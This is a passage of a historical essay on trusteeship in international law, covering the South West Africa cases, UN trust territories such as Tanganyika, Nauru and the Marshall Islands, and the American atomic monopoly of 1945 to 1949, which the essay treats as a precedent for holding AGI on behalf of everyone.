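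The last argument was from necessity. The Council could not overrule a mandatory that voted against it, and the advisory opinions it could request were not binding, so a mandatory could ignore its mandate at will unless individual states could sue. The majority accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion. They held that the system's designers had deliberately made it impossible for the Council to impose its views, and had taken the risk "with open eyes". The Court knew of no case in which a mandatory had blocked a decision with its vote, partly because mandatories sometimes stayed away so that the others could decide without them. The majority added that duties no legal process can enforce had always been common between states.

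The objection that their ruling might leave nobody entitled to demand that South Africa perform the mandate did not persuade them either. They reasoned that if no such right existed, the Court could not invent one and had to accept the consequences.

### The dissents

Seven judges dissented. One of them, Koo, argued that if Article 7 had covered only missionaries, its drafters would have named the missionary clause. Instead they wrote "the provisions of the Mandate", in an instrument that began with the welfare of the inhabitants. Quoting a Chinese proverb, he asked why anyone would write a long essay on such a small subject.

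Koo also used the Council's weakness to argue for the other side. The mandate system's drafters knew that a mandatory could vote against the Council, and they were too experienced to expect every mandatory to yield out of good will, so they added a court as a last resort. He pointed out that even McNair and Read, who in 1950 had denied that the UN inherited the League's supervision, still thought that former League members had a legal interest in the proper exercise of the mandate. He thought the majority had borrowed too much from private-law guardianship and its narrow definition of a party, whereas the mandate system was a new kind of institution in which states were jointly responsible for people who could not speak for themselves.

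The two sides also read the drafting history differently. The majority noted that the court clause first appeared alongside proposals about trade and missionaries, and inferred that it existed to protect those interests. Koo replied that when the Americans proposed the clause, Britain and France accepted the principle of going to court and objected only to letting individuals do so.

Jessup, an American, called the judgment "completely unfounded in law". He thought it in effect reversed the 1962 ruling, on a ground that South Africa had left out of its final submissions. The majority replied that South Africa had denied the applicants' legal interest in its written pleadings. Jessup also stressed that Ethiopia and Liberia wanted no damages. They were asking, at least in part, for a declaration of what the mandate meant, and he thought Article 7 entitled them to one without proof of any further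 interest. He found the charge about military bases groundless and thought it likely that conditions in the territory had improved since 1960. But he insisted that the Court had not cleared South Africa of breaking its trust, because it had never ruled on that question.

Defenders of the judgment thought these critics misunderstood what a court is for. Marshall, in *Justice and the International Court*, complained that they confused correct legal procedure with the law legislators make when they set policy.

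The dissenters seem to have the better case on the wording of Article 7, since "any dispute whatever" is a strange way to describe quarrels over missionaries. The majority's argument from the design of the League is harder to dismiss. Governments that insisted on a vote over their own supervision may well have wanted to prevent other states from taking them to court, and the minorities treaties show that their lawyers knew how to provide for such suits plainly. The drafters may have left the matter unclear because a clear answer would have prevented an agreement.

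As a result, South Africa might still owe the people of South West Africa a duty that nobody could enforce in court. In a charitable trust, an attorney general could have sued. The League's Council had played a similar role, but it ceased to exist while South Africa still controlled the territory. The litigation over OpenAI's promises also raises the problem of who can sue.

The ban on suing on others' behalf has since weakened. In a 1970 case about a Canadian company, the Court remarked that states owe some duties, including protection from racial discrimination, to the international community as a whole. In 2022 it let The Gambia sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, although The Gambia had suffered no injury. That case rested on a treaty both states had joined, so it does not mean that any state may enforce any promise made to humanity.

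### Ending the mandate

Asian and African governments had spent six years on a case that the Court rejected over whether the applicants had a legal interest, a question it could have decided at the start. AALCO, an organisation through which these governments consult on international law, complained that the Court had apparently settled that question in 1962, and that the crucial questions about South Africa's obligations remained unanswered. Within six weeks of the judgment, South African police fought guerrillas of the South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), the main independence movement, in the first clash of a war that lasted more than two decades. The judgment discredited the main peaceful alternative to the war, though it did not cause the war, since SWAPO had been training fighters for years.

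On 27 October 1966, without waiting for another case, the General Assembly adopted resolution 2145 by 114 votes to two. The resolution, reprinted by AALCO, reaffirmed the people's "inalienable right" to freedom and independence, declared the mandate at an end, and made the UN responsible for the territory, which the Assembly later renamed Namibia. South Africa did not leave. In 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked the Court what the legal consequences were.

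The International Court of Justice held in *Legal Consequences for the continued presence of South Africa in Namibia* (1971) that the mandate had survived the League, that the UN had inherited its supervision, and that the General Assembly had validly ended the mandate. South Africa objected that the League Covenant contained no power of revocation. The Court replied that a serious breach normally entitles the other side to end an agreement, even if the text doesn't mention that right. It advised by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to withdraw, and by a smaller majority that other states must avoid dealings that would treat South African rule as lawful.

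The two judges who voted against withdrawal, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice and André Gros, had both been in the 1966 majority. They denied that the Assembly could revoke the mandate by a vote. It was also fair to object that no court had ever tried the charge of breach, and that the Assembly had in effect been both accuser and judge. The Court considered the evidence sufficient without a trial, since apartheid was written into South Africa's published laws. It turned down South Africa's offer of a plebiscite in the territory.

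South Africa rejected the opinion and kept control of the soldiers, police and tax offices in Namibia. The UN had ended South Africa's trust and, in 1967, created a council to govern Namibia as the new trustee until independence, but South Africa would not let the council in. In 1974 the council prohibited anyone from taking the territory's natural resources without its permission. Two years later a large uranium mine at Rössing began production under South African authority, and Britain bought some of the output. The United States, Britain and France vetoed arms embargoes over Namibia in 1975 and 1976.

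Legal defeat still weakened South Africa's position. No other government recognised its title to the territory, and when the Security Council adopted a plan for independence in 1978, with elections under UN supervision, it assumed that South Africa would have to leave. South Africa accepted the plan in principle and then delayed it for ten years. In December 1988, after a long and expensive war in Angola, it agreed to carry out the plan in return for the withdrawal of Cuban troops from that country. Namibians voted in November 1989, and SWAPO won. Independence came on 21 March 1990, more than 23 years after the Assembly had declared the mandate over. Walvis Bay, the only deep-water port on Namibia's coast, had never been part of the mandate, and South Africa kept it for another four years.

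## The UN trust territories: Tanganyika, Somaliland, Nauru and the Pacific Islands

South Africa refused to bring its mandate under the United Nations, but other governments signed trusteeship agreements for ten former mandates. Italy signed one for Somaliland, a colony it had lost in the Second World War. About twenty million people lived in these eleven trust territories, according to *A Voice From Africa* (1953), a United Nations booklet for the general public. Tanganyika had nearly eight million of them and the Pacific island of Nauru about 3,000.

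All eleven trusts had ended by 1994, and most of the territories became independent or joined an independent state. But most neighboring colonies, which the UN did not supervise in this way, became independent at about the same time, so the dates alone cannot show whether supervision worked. A better test is how the trustees responded when the UN objected.

### What the Charter added

Chapter XII of the UN Charter set a goal at which trusteeship would end, which the League's Covenant had not done for mandates. Under Article 76, the state that governed a trust territory, called the administering authority, had to promote the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government or independence". The article set no date, and it required the outcome to suit each territory's circumstances and its people's "freely expressed wishes". A government that wanted to stay could always argue that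 the circumstances were not yet right.

Under Article 79 of the UN Charter, "the states directly concerned", not the inhabitants, set the terms of each trust, subject to UN approval. Article 81 allowed the UN to govern a territory itself, but the states never used that option.

The trustees were supervised by a new body under the General Assembly, the Trusteeship Council. Half of its members were administering authorities and half were not. In January 1954 the administering members were Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, New Zealand and the United States, and the others were China, El Salvador, Haiti, India, Syria and the Soviet Union. Members represented their governments, unlike the experts on the League's Mandates Commission. A tied proposal failed, so the administering states could block criticism by voting together, but they needed a vote from the other half to pass a resolution praising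 themselves. They were a small minority in the General Assembly, but a decision on trusteeship there needed two-thirds of the votes.

Articles 87 and 88 gave the Council three ways to find out what was happening in a territory. Each administering authority had to answer an annual questionnaire on subjects from political parties to imports of pots and pans. Anyone could petition the UN directly, and some petitioners came to New York to speak. A Cameroonian asked for a wooden leg, the donkey-cart drivers of Mogadishu complained about their taxes, and the leaders of Western Samoa asked for self-government. The Council also sent a mission to each territory about every three years, normally with two members from each side, though the administering authority had to agree to the dates.

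The Council could only make recommendations, but ordinary colonies had much less oversight. The Charter described their government as a "sacred trust" too, but only required their rulers to send the UN information about economic, social and educational conditions. According to the United Nations booklet, this arrangement covered 59 territories with about 150 million people.

### The Meru land petition

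Britain governed Tanganyika, now the mainland of Tanzania. German settlers had taken much of the land around Mount Meru before the First World War, and in 1929 and 1930 the Meru people bought back two of the farms. After the Second World War the government planned a single block of European ranches and dairy farms nearby that would include the two Meru farms. Officials argued that this would make cattle disease easier to control, assuming that Africans could not ranch to European standards. They offered the Meru other land, compensation, free transport and a year without taxes.

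The Meru Citizens' Union petitioned the UN in August 1951. Tanganyika's legislature then passed a special law permitting compulsory removal, and between 17 November and 12 December officials cleared the two farms and destroyed almost 500 huts. An unnamed observer described the dispute in a letter from nearby Arusha, released as the CIA's *Meru* (1953). The writer leaned towards the government. He accepted its figure of 1,500 people affected rather than the petitioners' 3,000, and saw no reason to think the new land was worse. But he also reported that local officials had opposed the scheme, and that people in the area attributed it to a group of European settlers.

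The Council did not deal with the petition until the summer of 1952, more than six months after the eviction. Kirilo Japhet of the Citizens' Union and his lawyer, Earle Seaton, presented the case in person. The Council regretted the eviction, urged Britain to pay generous compensation, and recommended that Britain not move African communities in future without their collective consent. It did not ask Britain to return the land, and even advised the government to work harder at persuading the Meru that moving was good for them. Tanganyika's governor said that nothing in the resolution conflicted with what he was already doing.

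Japhet then took the case to the UN General Assembly's committee on trusteeship. In the record, *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952), he explained that the governor was the "legal trustee" of all African land and therefore its owner. Pakistan's delegate asked whether he was trustee of the European land as well. Japhet answered that Africans knew only that their land could simply be taken away. They could not turn to the courts either, because the special law had made the eviction legal.

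Britain's representative, W. A. C. Mathieson, replied that Britain was responsible for all eight million Africans in Tanganyika, and that the "stubborn conservatism" of a small group should not hold back the development of the whole territory. A trustee with millions of beneficiaries sometimes has to disappoint a few of them, but the same argument would justify almost any loss a trustee imposed on a minority. It was weak here because the land was going to European ranchers, thirteen of them by Japhet's count.

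The committee voted 32 to 17 to invite Britain to return the land. A few days later the full Assembly rejected two drafts, one asking Britain to return it and another merely expressing regret. Britain kept to its plan. The petition did not recover any land, but it showed Tanganyikans what to expect from their trustee. The Citizen's *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, an opinion piece in a Tanzanian newspaper, credits the UN with a resolution in favour of the Meru, although only a committee had passed one. It also says that Japhet then travelled around the country, with support from Julius Nyerere and other leaders, telling people about the case, which became a rallying point for the nationalist movement.

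### A timetable for Tanganyika

A UN mission that visited Tanganyika in 1954 suggested that the territory could become self-governing within twenty to twenty-five years. The General Assembly had asked Britain for an estimate but had not received one. The mission's chairman, a New Zealander, dissented from the main recommendations. Of the other three members, the American sided with those from India and El Salvador, two countries that governed no trust territories.

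India's delegate, who had been on the mission, defended the estimate in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Fifteenth Session, 593rd Meeting* (1955). He argued that twenty-five years was enough to train replacements for most of the 2,800 European officials in Tanganyika, and that announcing a target would speed up the preparation. He also found it hard to see why Britain objected, since it had voted for a much shorter trusteeship in Somaliland. The French delegate thought it dangerous to fix a date unless a territory was already very close to self-government, because early independence might leave it politically isolated.

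The next day Alan Lennox-Boyd, the colonial secretary, told the Commons that the proposal for a timetable was "wholly unacceptable". In Hansard's *HC Deb 09 March 1955 vol 538 cc417-22* (1955), he accepted that the UN could inquire into the government of Tanganyika and that Britain had to help, but insisted that Britain alone would decide which recommendations to carry out. By 4 May, according to Hansard, he could report that the Council had not endorsed the timetable either.

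Nyerere, the president of the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), had spoken to the Council on 7 March, the day before the Indian delegate defended the mission. He returned in June 1957 and sat at the same table as the Tanganyika government's representative. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of the annual report of the Administering Authority*, he pointed out that Africans made up 98 per cent of the population but had only ten of the thirty seats on the representative side of the legislature, with ten each for Europeans and Asians. TANU was asking for half the seats, which its opponents had called undemocratic.

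The government had also stopped Nyerere from holding a public meeting, saying his earlier speeches were inflammatory. He told the Council that he had a tape recording of one of these speeches, that an official had listened to it, and that it contained none of the remarks the government complained of. Under the League he could not have answered the government in person.

Nyerere estimated that Tanganyika needed ten to twelve years to become independent, but it took four and a half. TANU won the elections that began in 1958, and British ministers, who had just fought a long and brutal war against rebels in neighbouring Kenya, decided that leaving Tanganyika would be cheaper than holding on. In July 1961, according to The Citizen's *TZ@60*, Nyerere addressed the Council again, this time as prime minister. Independence followed on 9 December, at least thirteen years sooner than under the timetable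 Britain had called unrealistic. The UN had not chosen the date, but it had given Nyerere a public hearing, and British officials knew they would have to explain in New York any attempt to ban his party.

### Somaliland's ten years

The wartime allies could not agree on what to do with Italy's African colonies, so they left the decision to the General Assembly. Many Somalis did not want Italy back. In January 1948, when an allied commission came to Mogadishu to ask people what they wanted, more than fifty Italians and at least fourteen Somalis died in a riot. The Assembly still gave Italy the trust in November 1949, largely because Latin American states supported it. In return, the states that favoured independence got a deadline of ten years from the date the Assembly approved the trusteeship agreement. The Assembly approved it in December 1950.

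Supervision was also closer than elsewhere. An advisory council of delegates from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines sat in Mogadishu, so Somalis with complaints did not have to wait three years for a visiting mission. Italy took part in the Trusteeship Council's work without a vote until it joined the UN in 1955.

Supporters of independence in Tanganyika had to show that the people were ready, whereas Somaliland's deadline required Italy to prepare the people in time or get the Assembly's permission to stay longer. Italian officials opened schools for administrators, held town elections in 1954 and national ones in 1956, and then let a Somali government under Abdullahi Issa take office, although the Italian administrator kept a veto. Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early, so that it could unite with British Somaliland. Britain had hurried to free its own colony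 in time, so the trust territory's deadline also brought forward the independence of a colony that the Trusteeship Council did not supervise.

The new state was poorly prepared. It depended on foreign money to balance its budget, its border with Ethiopia was still unsettled, and it had to combine Italian and British systems of law and administration. Somali had no official script until 1972, so officials in the two halves of the country wrote to one another in different European languages. The army seized power in 1969. All of this supports the French argument that a date fixed in advance can arrive too early. But more time under foreign rule did not guarantee better preparation. The Belgian Congo had no deadline, and it became independent the day before Somaliland, after more than fifty years of Belgian rule. It had only a few dozen university graduates, and its army mutinied within a week.

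### Nauru's phosphate

Australia, Britain and New Zealand were joint trustees of Nauru, and Australia governed it for all three. They also controlled the island's phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. Under a 1919 agreement, the British Phosphate Commissioners mined the phosphate and sold it to the three countries at roughly cost. The mines therefore recorded little profit, and farmers in the trustees' own countries gained by paying less than the market price. For decades Nauruans received a royalty of only a few pence a ton.

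Trust law would call this self-dealing. It was harder to detect than ordinary theft because an auditor looking for the trustee's profit would have found little. Measuring the loss required comparing the price with what unrelated buyers would have paid, and the commissioners were slow to disclose their finances.

In 1953 a UN mission to Nauru saw that phosphate mining had left what the United Nations booklet describes as a "forest of coral pinnacles". The Trusteeship Council repeatedly asked for more information about the mining and a larger share of the proceeds for the Nauruans. Royalties rose, and rose steeply in the last years of the trust. In 1965 and 1966 the General Assembly went further and asked the trustees to restore the mined land.

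Australia preferred to move the Nauruans and offered them Curtis Island, off the coast of Queensland. The Nauruans refused in 1964 because they would have become Australians and lost their nation. Under their head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, they negotiated instead for the mines and for independence. In 1967 they agreed to buy the phosphate works from their trustees for A$21 million, and Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968. By that time mining had ruined about a third of the island, and the trustees had not agreed to repair the land.

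Independence made Nauru a state, which gave it access to the International Court of Justice. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia there over the land mined before July 1967, and Australia asked the court to dismiss the case. In *Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992), the judges rejected most of Australia's objections, including, by twelve votes to one, a claim that Nauru had acted in bad faith.

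Australia had also argued that the General Assembly released the trustees from any further claims by ending the trust in 1967 without reserving any. This argument had some support from a 1963 case, in which the Court declined to rule on Cameroon's complaint that Britain had mismanaged another trust territory, partly because that trust was already over. But in 1992 the judges held that the Assembly had not released Australia, since everyone in 1967 knew that the question of restoring the land was still open. A trustee may therefore still have to answer for its conduct after the trust ends.

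Australia's most difficult objection was that the Court could not rule on its conduct without also judging Britain and New Zealand, which were not parties to the case. By nine votes to four, the Court held that it could decide Australia's responsibility without first deciding theirs. If the minority had prevailed, trustees could have protected themselves from lawsuits by acting jointly and making sure that at least one of them did not accept the Court's jurisdiction.

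The ruling only allowed the case to go ahead. In August 1993, before the judges could decide whether Australia had breached its duties as trustee, Australia agreed to pay Nauru A$107 million without admitting liability. A$57 million was due within about a year and A$50 million over twenty years. Britain and New Zealand later contributed A$12 million each.

Nauru did not manage its wealth well either. Its own governments went on mining, and by the early 2000s bad investments and overspending had consumed most of a fund once worth more than A$1 billion. This would not excuse the cheap fertiliser, though a defender of the old arrangement could cite it as proof that the Nauruans needed a trustee. A trustee cannot keep a beneficiary's money on the grounds that the beneficiary would have wasted it.

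### The Pacific Islands as a strategic trust

The United States captured the Marshall, Caroline and Northern Mariana Islands from Japan, which had held them under a League mandate. American military leaders wanted to annex the islands, but the State Department worried that this would break the Allies' wartime promise not to seek territory. The UN Charter offered a compromise. Article 82 allowed a trusteeship agreement to designate all or part of a territory as a strategic area, and Article 83 moved the UN's powers over that area from the General Assembly to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

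On 2 April 1947 the Security Council passed Resolution 21, approving an agreement that made the whole Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands a strategic area. The agreement allowed the United States to build bases there and to close areas for security reasons. In the closed areas, the United States could decide how far the UN's rules on reports, petitions and visits applied. Nobody could change or end the agreement without American consent. The United States also agreed to protect the inhabitants' health and to guard them against losing their land.

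Article 83 kept the Article 76 goals in force, and from 1949 the Trusteeship Council examined political, economic, social and educational conditions in the islands for the Security Council. Islanders could still petition, and missions still visited. The missions' criticism sometimes had an effect, and after a harsh report in 1961 the Kennedy administration roughly doubled the territory's budget. But the administration also wanted to tie the islands permanently to the United States, an aim set out in a 1962 presidential memorandum, and it improved schools and clinics partly to win a future vote.

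### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands: two in July 1946, before the trusteeship began, and 65 under it, between April 1948 and August 1958. President Truman had already called American control of the bomb a "sacred trust", so the United States now claimed to hold the islands in trust for their inhabitants and the bomb in trust for mankind. The US Navy moved 167 people from Bikini before the first tests. In December 1947 it moved the people of Enewetak, and the United States told the Security Council that it had closed the atoll.

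On 1 March 1954 the Bravo nuclear test had a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times what the scientists had expected. Fallout reached about 240 islanders on Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrik. The Americans took about two days to evacuate Rongelap, and many of its people fell ill and developed burns. On 11 March the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that there had been no burns and that everyone was well.

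In April, more than a hundred Marshallese signed a petition to the UN asking the United States to stop the tests at once. If the tests were truly necessary for the good of everyone in the world, they wanted the United States to move people to safety first, teach them how to protect themselves, and pay properly for the land it took. They explained that land was where they grew food and built houses, and also where they buried their dead.

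The Trusteeship Council responded on 15 July by rejecting proposals from India and the Soviet Union to halt the testing. It urged the United States, if that country considered further tests necessary for world peace and security, to make sure that no inhabitants were in danger again, and it recommended compensation. Article 76 lists peace and security as the first goal of trusteeship, ahead of the inhabitants' welfare, and the Council let the trustee judge what peace required. The United States carried out 50 more tests in the Marshalls.

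Marshallese communities sued in American courts in the 1980s, but the agreement that gave the Marshall Islands self-government in 1986 ended those lawsuits. In exchange, the United States paid $150 million into a fund and agreed to a tribunal in the Marshall Islands to hear claims. The judges could award whatever they thought the damage was worth, but the settlement gave them only $45.75 million for awards, plus anything left over from the fund.

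| Claim | Award | Tribunal's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Enewetak land (2000) | $325 million | $1.6 million |
| Bikini land (2001) | $563 million | $2.3 million |
| Utrik land (2006) | $307 million | None |
| Rongelap land (2007) | $1,031 million | None |
| Personal injury | about $96 million | about $73 million |

The tribunal awarded about $2.3 billion and paid about 3 per cent of it. These figures overstate the gap between harm and payment in one respect, because the United States had also paid the atolls directly, and the judges had deducted earlier payments from the land awards. American officials count more than $600 million in assistance altogether and regard the 1986 settlement as final. The Marshallese government asked Congress for more in 2000, arguing that the damage was greater than its negotiators could have known, partly because the United States was still keeping many documents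 secret when they negotiated. The Bush administration opposed the request. In 2010 the US Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from Bikini and Enewetak. A new agreement that Congress approved in 2024 provides $700 million for a trust fund whose purposes include addressing the legacy of the tests.

### Supervision and the end of empire

Trust territories generally did not become independent much earlier than their neighbours. French Togoland and French Cameroon became independent in 1960, along with most of France's African colonies. Ruanda-Urundi, under Belgium, followed in 1962, two years after the Belgian Congo. The closest comparison is on the island of New Guinea, where Australia held the north-east as a trust territory and the south-east, Papua, as its own possession. The two became independent as one country in 1975.

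Tanganyika, a trust territory, became independent ten months before Uganda and two years before Kenya, which were not. Western Samoa, also a trust territory, became independent eight years before Fiji, a colony. Other causes contributed to these gaps, since Kenya had far more white settlers than Tanganyika. Even so, the comparisons probably understate the effect of UN supervision, because it also helped people outside the trust territories. Australia governed Papua together with the trust territory of New Guinea, so Papuans also benefited when a UN mission pressed for an elected parliament in 1962. Anti-colonial governments used the hearings on trust territories to develop arguments that they later applied to every colony, as in the General Assembly's Resolution 1514 of 1960. The effect of supervision therefore can't be completely separated from that of the wider end of empire.

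Somaliland is the strongest evidence that trusteeship had a legal effect, because the General Assembly set its independence date in 1949, when few people expected most of Africa to be independent within fifteen years. Cameroon is strong evidence that this effect was limited. In 1955 France banned the main party demanding independence there, and it fought a war against the party's supporters, who had sent the UN tens of thousands of petitions. The petitions did not stop the war, and there were too many for the Trusteeship Council's members to read them all.

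Supervision worked best when the trustee had little to lose by leaving. Britain gave up little when it left Tanganyika, and after 1960 it would have had trouble justifying staying. Supervision worked badly when the trustee wanted something from the territory. The three governments that administered Nauru got cheap phosphate from it until 1967, and the United States finished its nuclear testing programme in the Marshall Islands. In both places the supervisors knew what was happening and objected to some of it, but nobody could make the trustees stop.

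The last trusteeship to end was that of Palau, in the western Carolines. In 1979 Palauans approved a constitution that banned nuclear weapons unless 75 per cent of voters agreed to allow them. The United States wanted its nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships to be able to operate there, and it wrote this into the agreement on self-government. Palauans voted on that agreement repeatedly over ten years, and usually a majority supported it, but never 75 per cent. In 1992 they lowered the threshold to a simple majority, and the next year they approved the agreement. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, with the United States responsible for its defence.

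The Trusteeship Council suspended its work on 1 November. It still exists because abolishing it would require amending the Charter, and it meets briefly every two years to elect a president and a vice-president.

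## The American atomic monopoly as a "sacred trust", 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from July 1945 until August 1949, is the closest precedent for a state that would hold AGI on behalf of everyone, because the American government both claimed to hold the bomb in trust and formally offered to end its monopoly. It signed no agreement about this trust and reported to nobody on it. By contrast, it governed the Marshall Islands under an agreement that set out its duties, and it had to report on them to the United Nations.

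### Truman's words

President Truman first claimed the trust in a broadcast on 9 August 1945, the day the United States bombed Nagasaki. His *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* (Truman, 1945) contains all four steps of the argument for trusteeship. He said the bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world", and that America's enemies had been looking for it too, so somebody was going to have it. He thanked God that it had come to the United States "instead of to our enemies". He concluded, "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force", to prevent its misuse and turn it to the service of mankind.

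That is an unusually frank answer to who appointed the trustee. In the same broadcast, Truman promised to keep using the bomb until Japan could no longer make war, and he described Hiroshima, where it had killed tens of thousands of civilians, as a military base. The misuse he spoke of did not include the bombing of Hiroshima.

He returned to the theme on 27 October, in a Navy Day speech to a huge crowd in New York's Central Park. According to Time magazine, he said "this new power of destruction we regard as a sacred trust", and that thoughtful people everywhere knew the United States would not violate it, because Americans loved peace. He then reviewed 47 warships in the Hudson while more than 1,200 navy planes flew overhead.

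The phrase "sacred trust" echoed the League Covenant and the UN Charter, but Truman accepted no duty to report like the ones in those treaties. He offered only the good character of the American people as assurance.

### The terms of November 1945

Truman had already limited what he was prepared to share. His *Special Message to the Congress on Atomic Energy* (Truman, 1945) proposed talks with Britain and Canada first and other nations later, and warned that the alternative might be a "desperate armament race". But he assured Congress that the talks would not cover how to make the bomb. A few days later he told reporters that countries wanting to catch up would have to do it on their own.

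On 15 November, Truman issued a joint declaration with Prime Ministers Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada. The three leaders accepted that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" of atomic weapons, and that the whole civilised world was responsible for putting the discovery to good use (Truman Library, 1945). They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same. They would share details of industrial uses only after "effective enforceable safeguards" had been devised, because producing atomic power and making bombs required much the same processes. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission that would work in stages, with success at each stage creating confidence for the next.

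This condition had a serious weakness, because the declaration did not say who would judge whether safeguards were good enough. Someone would have to, since the leaders also declared that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that an aggressive nation would not make atomic weapons. The judgement would therefore fall to the United States, the only country that already had atomic bombs.

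The next day John Foster Dulles, a Republican foreign policy adviser who later became secretary of state, suggested as a remedy that the United States ask the UN General Assembly what to do about the bomb and follow its answer, to prove it was serious about being a trustee. In January 1946 the Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, but told it to report to the Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

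### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The first detailed American plan for international control appeared in March 1946. It is named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, but a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe it as the most detailed such proposal produced in the United States.

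The consultants did not think inspection alone would work. If governments ran their own plants, inspectors would have to notice small amounts of material going missing from factories that were allowed to handle it. So they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments could do safer work under licence, such as running power stations, with fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Experts then believed this was possible, but it isn't. Inspection would become much easier, since any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

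The consultants also proposed that the authority spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would end up with all of them if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in phases and would not stop making bombs before the authority existed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American proposal to the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it in important ways. His plan, which Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, presented on 14 June, would have worked roughly as follows:

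1. Governments would adopt a charter that set out the authority's powers and the stages by which it would take control.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
3. It would manage all dangerous plants, license and inspect other atomic work, and have free access to look for secret activity.
4. Any country that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to prevent this.
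5. Once the controls and punishments were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

The American promise was also subject to "our constitutional processes", which in practice meant that the Senate could still reject the treaty.

Baruch thought the Security Council veto had to be removed so that violations could be punished quickly. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, other countries could respond without the Council's permission, and only war was likely to stop it. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

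Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, attacked the order of the stages. He argued that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to bargain with: American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress. The plan would make the Soviets reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process and lose little. Baruch did say that the charter should fix the stages in advance, which would have prevented the United States from adding new ones later but not from withdrawing partway through.

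### The Soviet proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan on 19 June. According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* in Papers Past, governments would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. The Soviet plan put disarmament before international controls, the reverse of the order in the American plan.

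| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| American bombs | The US gives them up once controls are working | The US destroys them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority runs them | Governments keep them |
| Checks | The authority's inspectors have free access | A committee under the Security Council monitors compliance |
| Punishment | The treaty sets it, and no veto applies | National law sets it, and the Security Council veto remains |

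Gromyko asked why countries needed stockpiles of atomic weapons if everyone agreed that atomic energy should benefit mankind, which was a fair question to put to the United States as a self-declared trustee. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed. According to *Soviet's Proposal* in Papers Past, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, and the major powers had kept researching both. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could know whether the Soviet Union was building some.

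Soviet officials recognised this weakness. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet side seemed to oppose any kind of verification. In November Stalin let Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov propose permanent inspection bodies, but they would belong to the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union still insisted on its veto.

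At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing the main points of the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the drafting committee could not agree on the passages denying violators any protection "by veto or otherwise", and that the Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control*, part of the US Energy Department's history of the bomb, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

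Both governments had reasons for distrust that better drafting could not have removed. The United States was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops stayed in eastern Europe, and American officials saw the bomb as their protection against a larger army. Stalin feared that foreign inspectors travelling around his country could see far more than uranium mines. The Soviet Union had also lost the vote by ten to none, which suggested how it might fare in a system without vetoes. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, long before he saw any American plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin expected Truman to keep his bombs too.

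### The break with Britain and Canada

The United States had no such reason to fear Britain and Canada, which had helped it build the bomb. British scientists had shown by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and many later joined the American project. Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory.

Roosevelt and Churchill had put the partnership in writing in two agreements that Congress did not know about. At Quebec in August 1943, they agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Churchill left it to the American president to decide Britain's postwar commercial benefits. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, they signed a note agreeing to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, unless both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could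 not find their copy of the note because someone had filed it with naval papers.

The day after the public declaration of November 1945, Truman, Attlee and King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective" cooperation between their countries. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, describes how he and Attlee disagreed over what this meant. Attlee wanted the information Britain needed to build large atomic plants. Truman replied in April 1946 that the memorandum's language was "very general", that the Quebec Agreement had not promised such help after the war, and that he would never have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him it promised this help. He also thought it would look bad to call for international control one day and agree to help build another country's plant the next.

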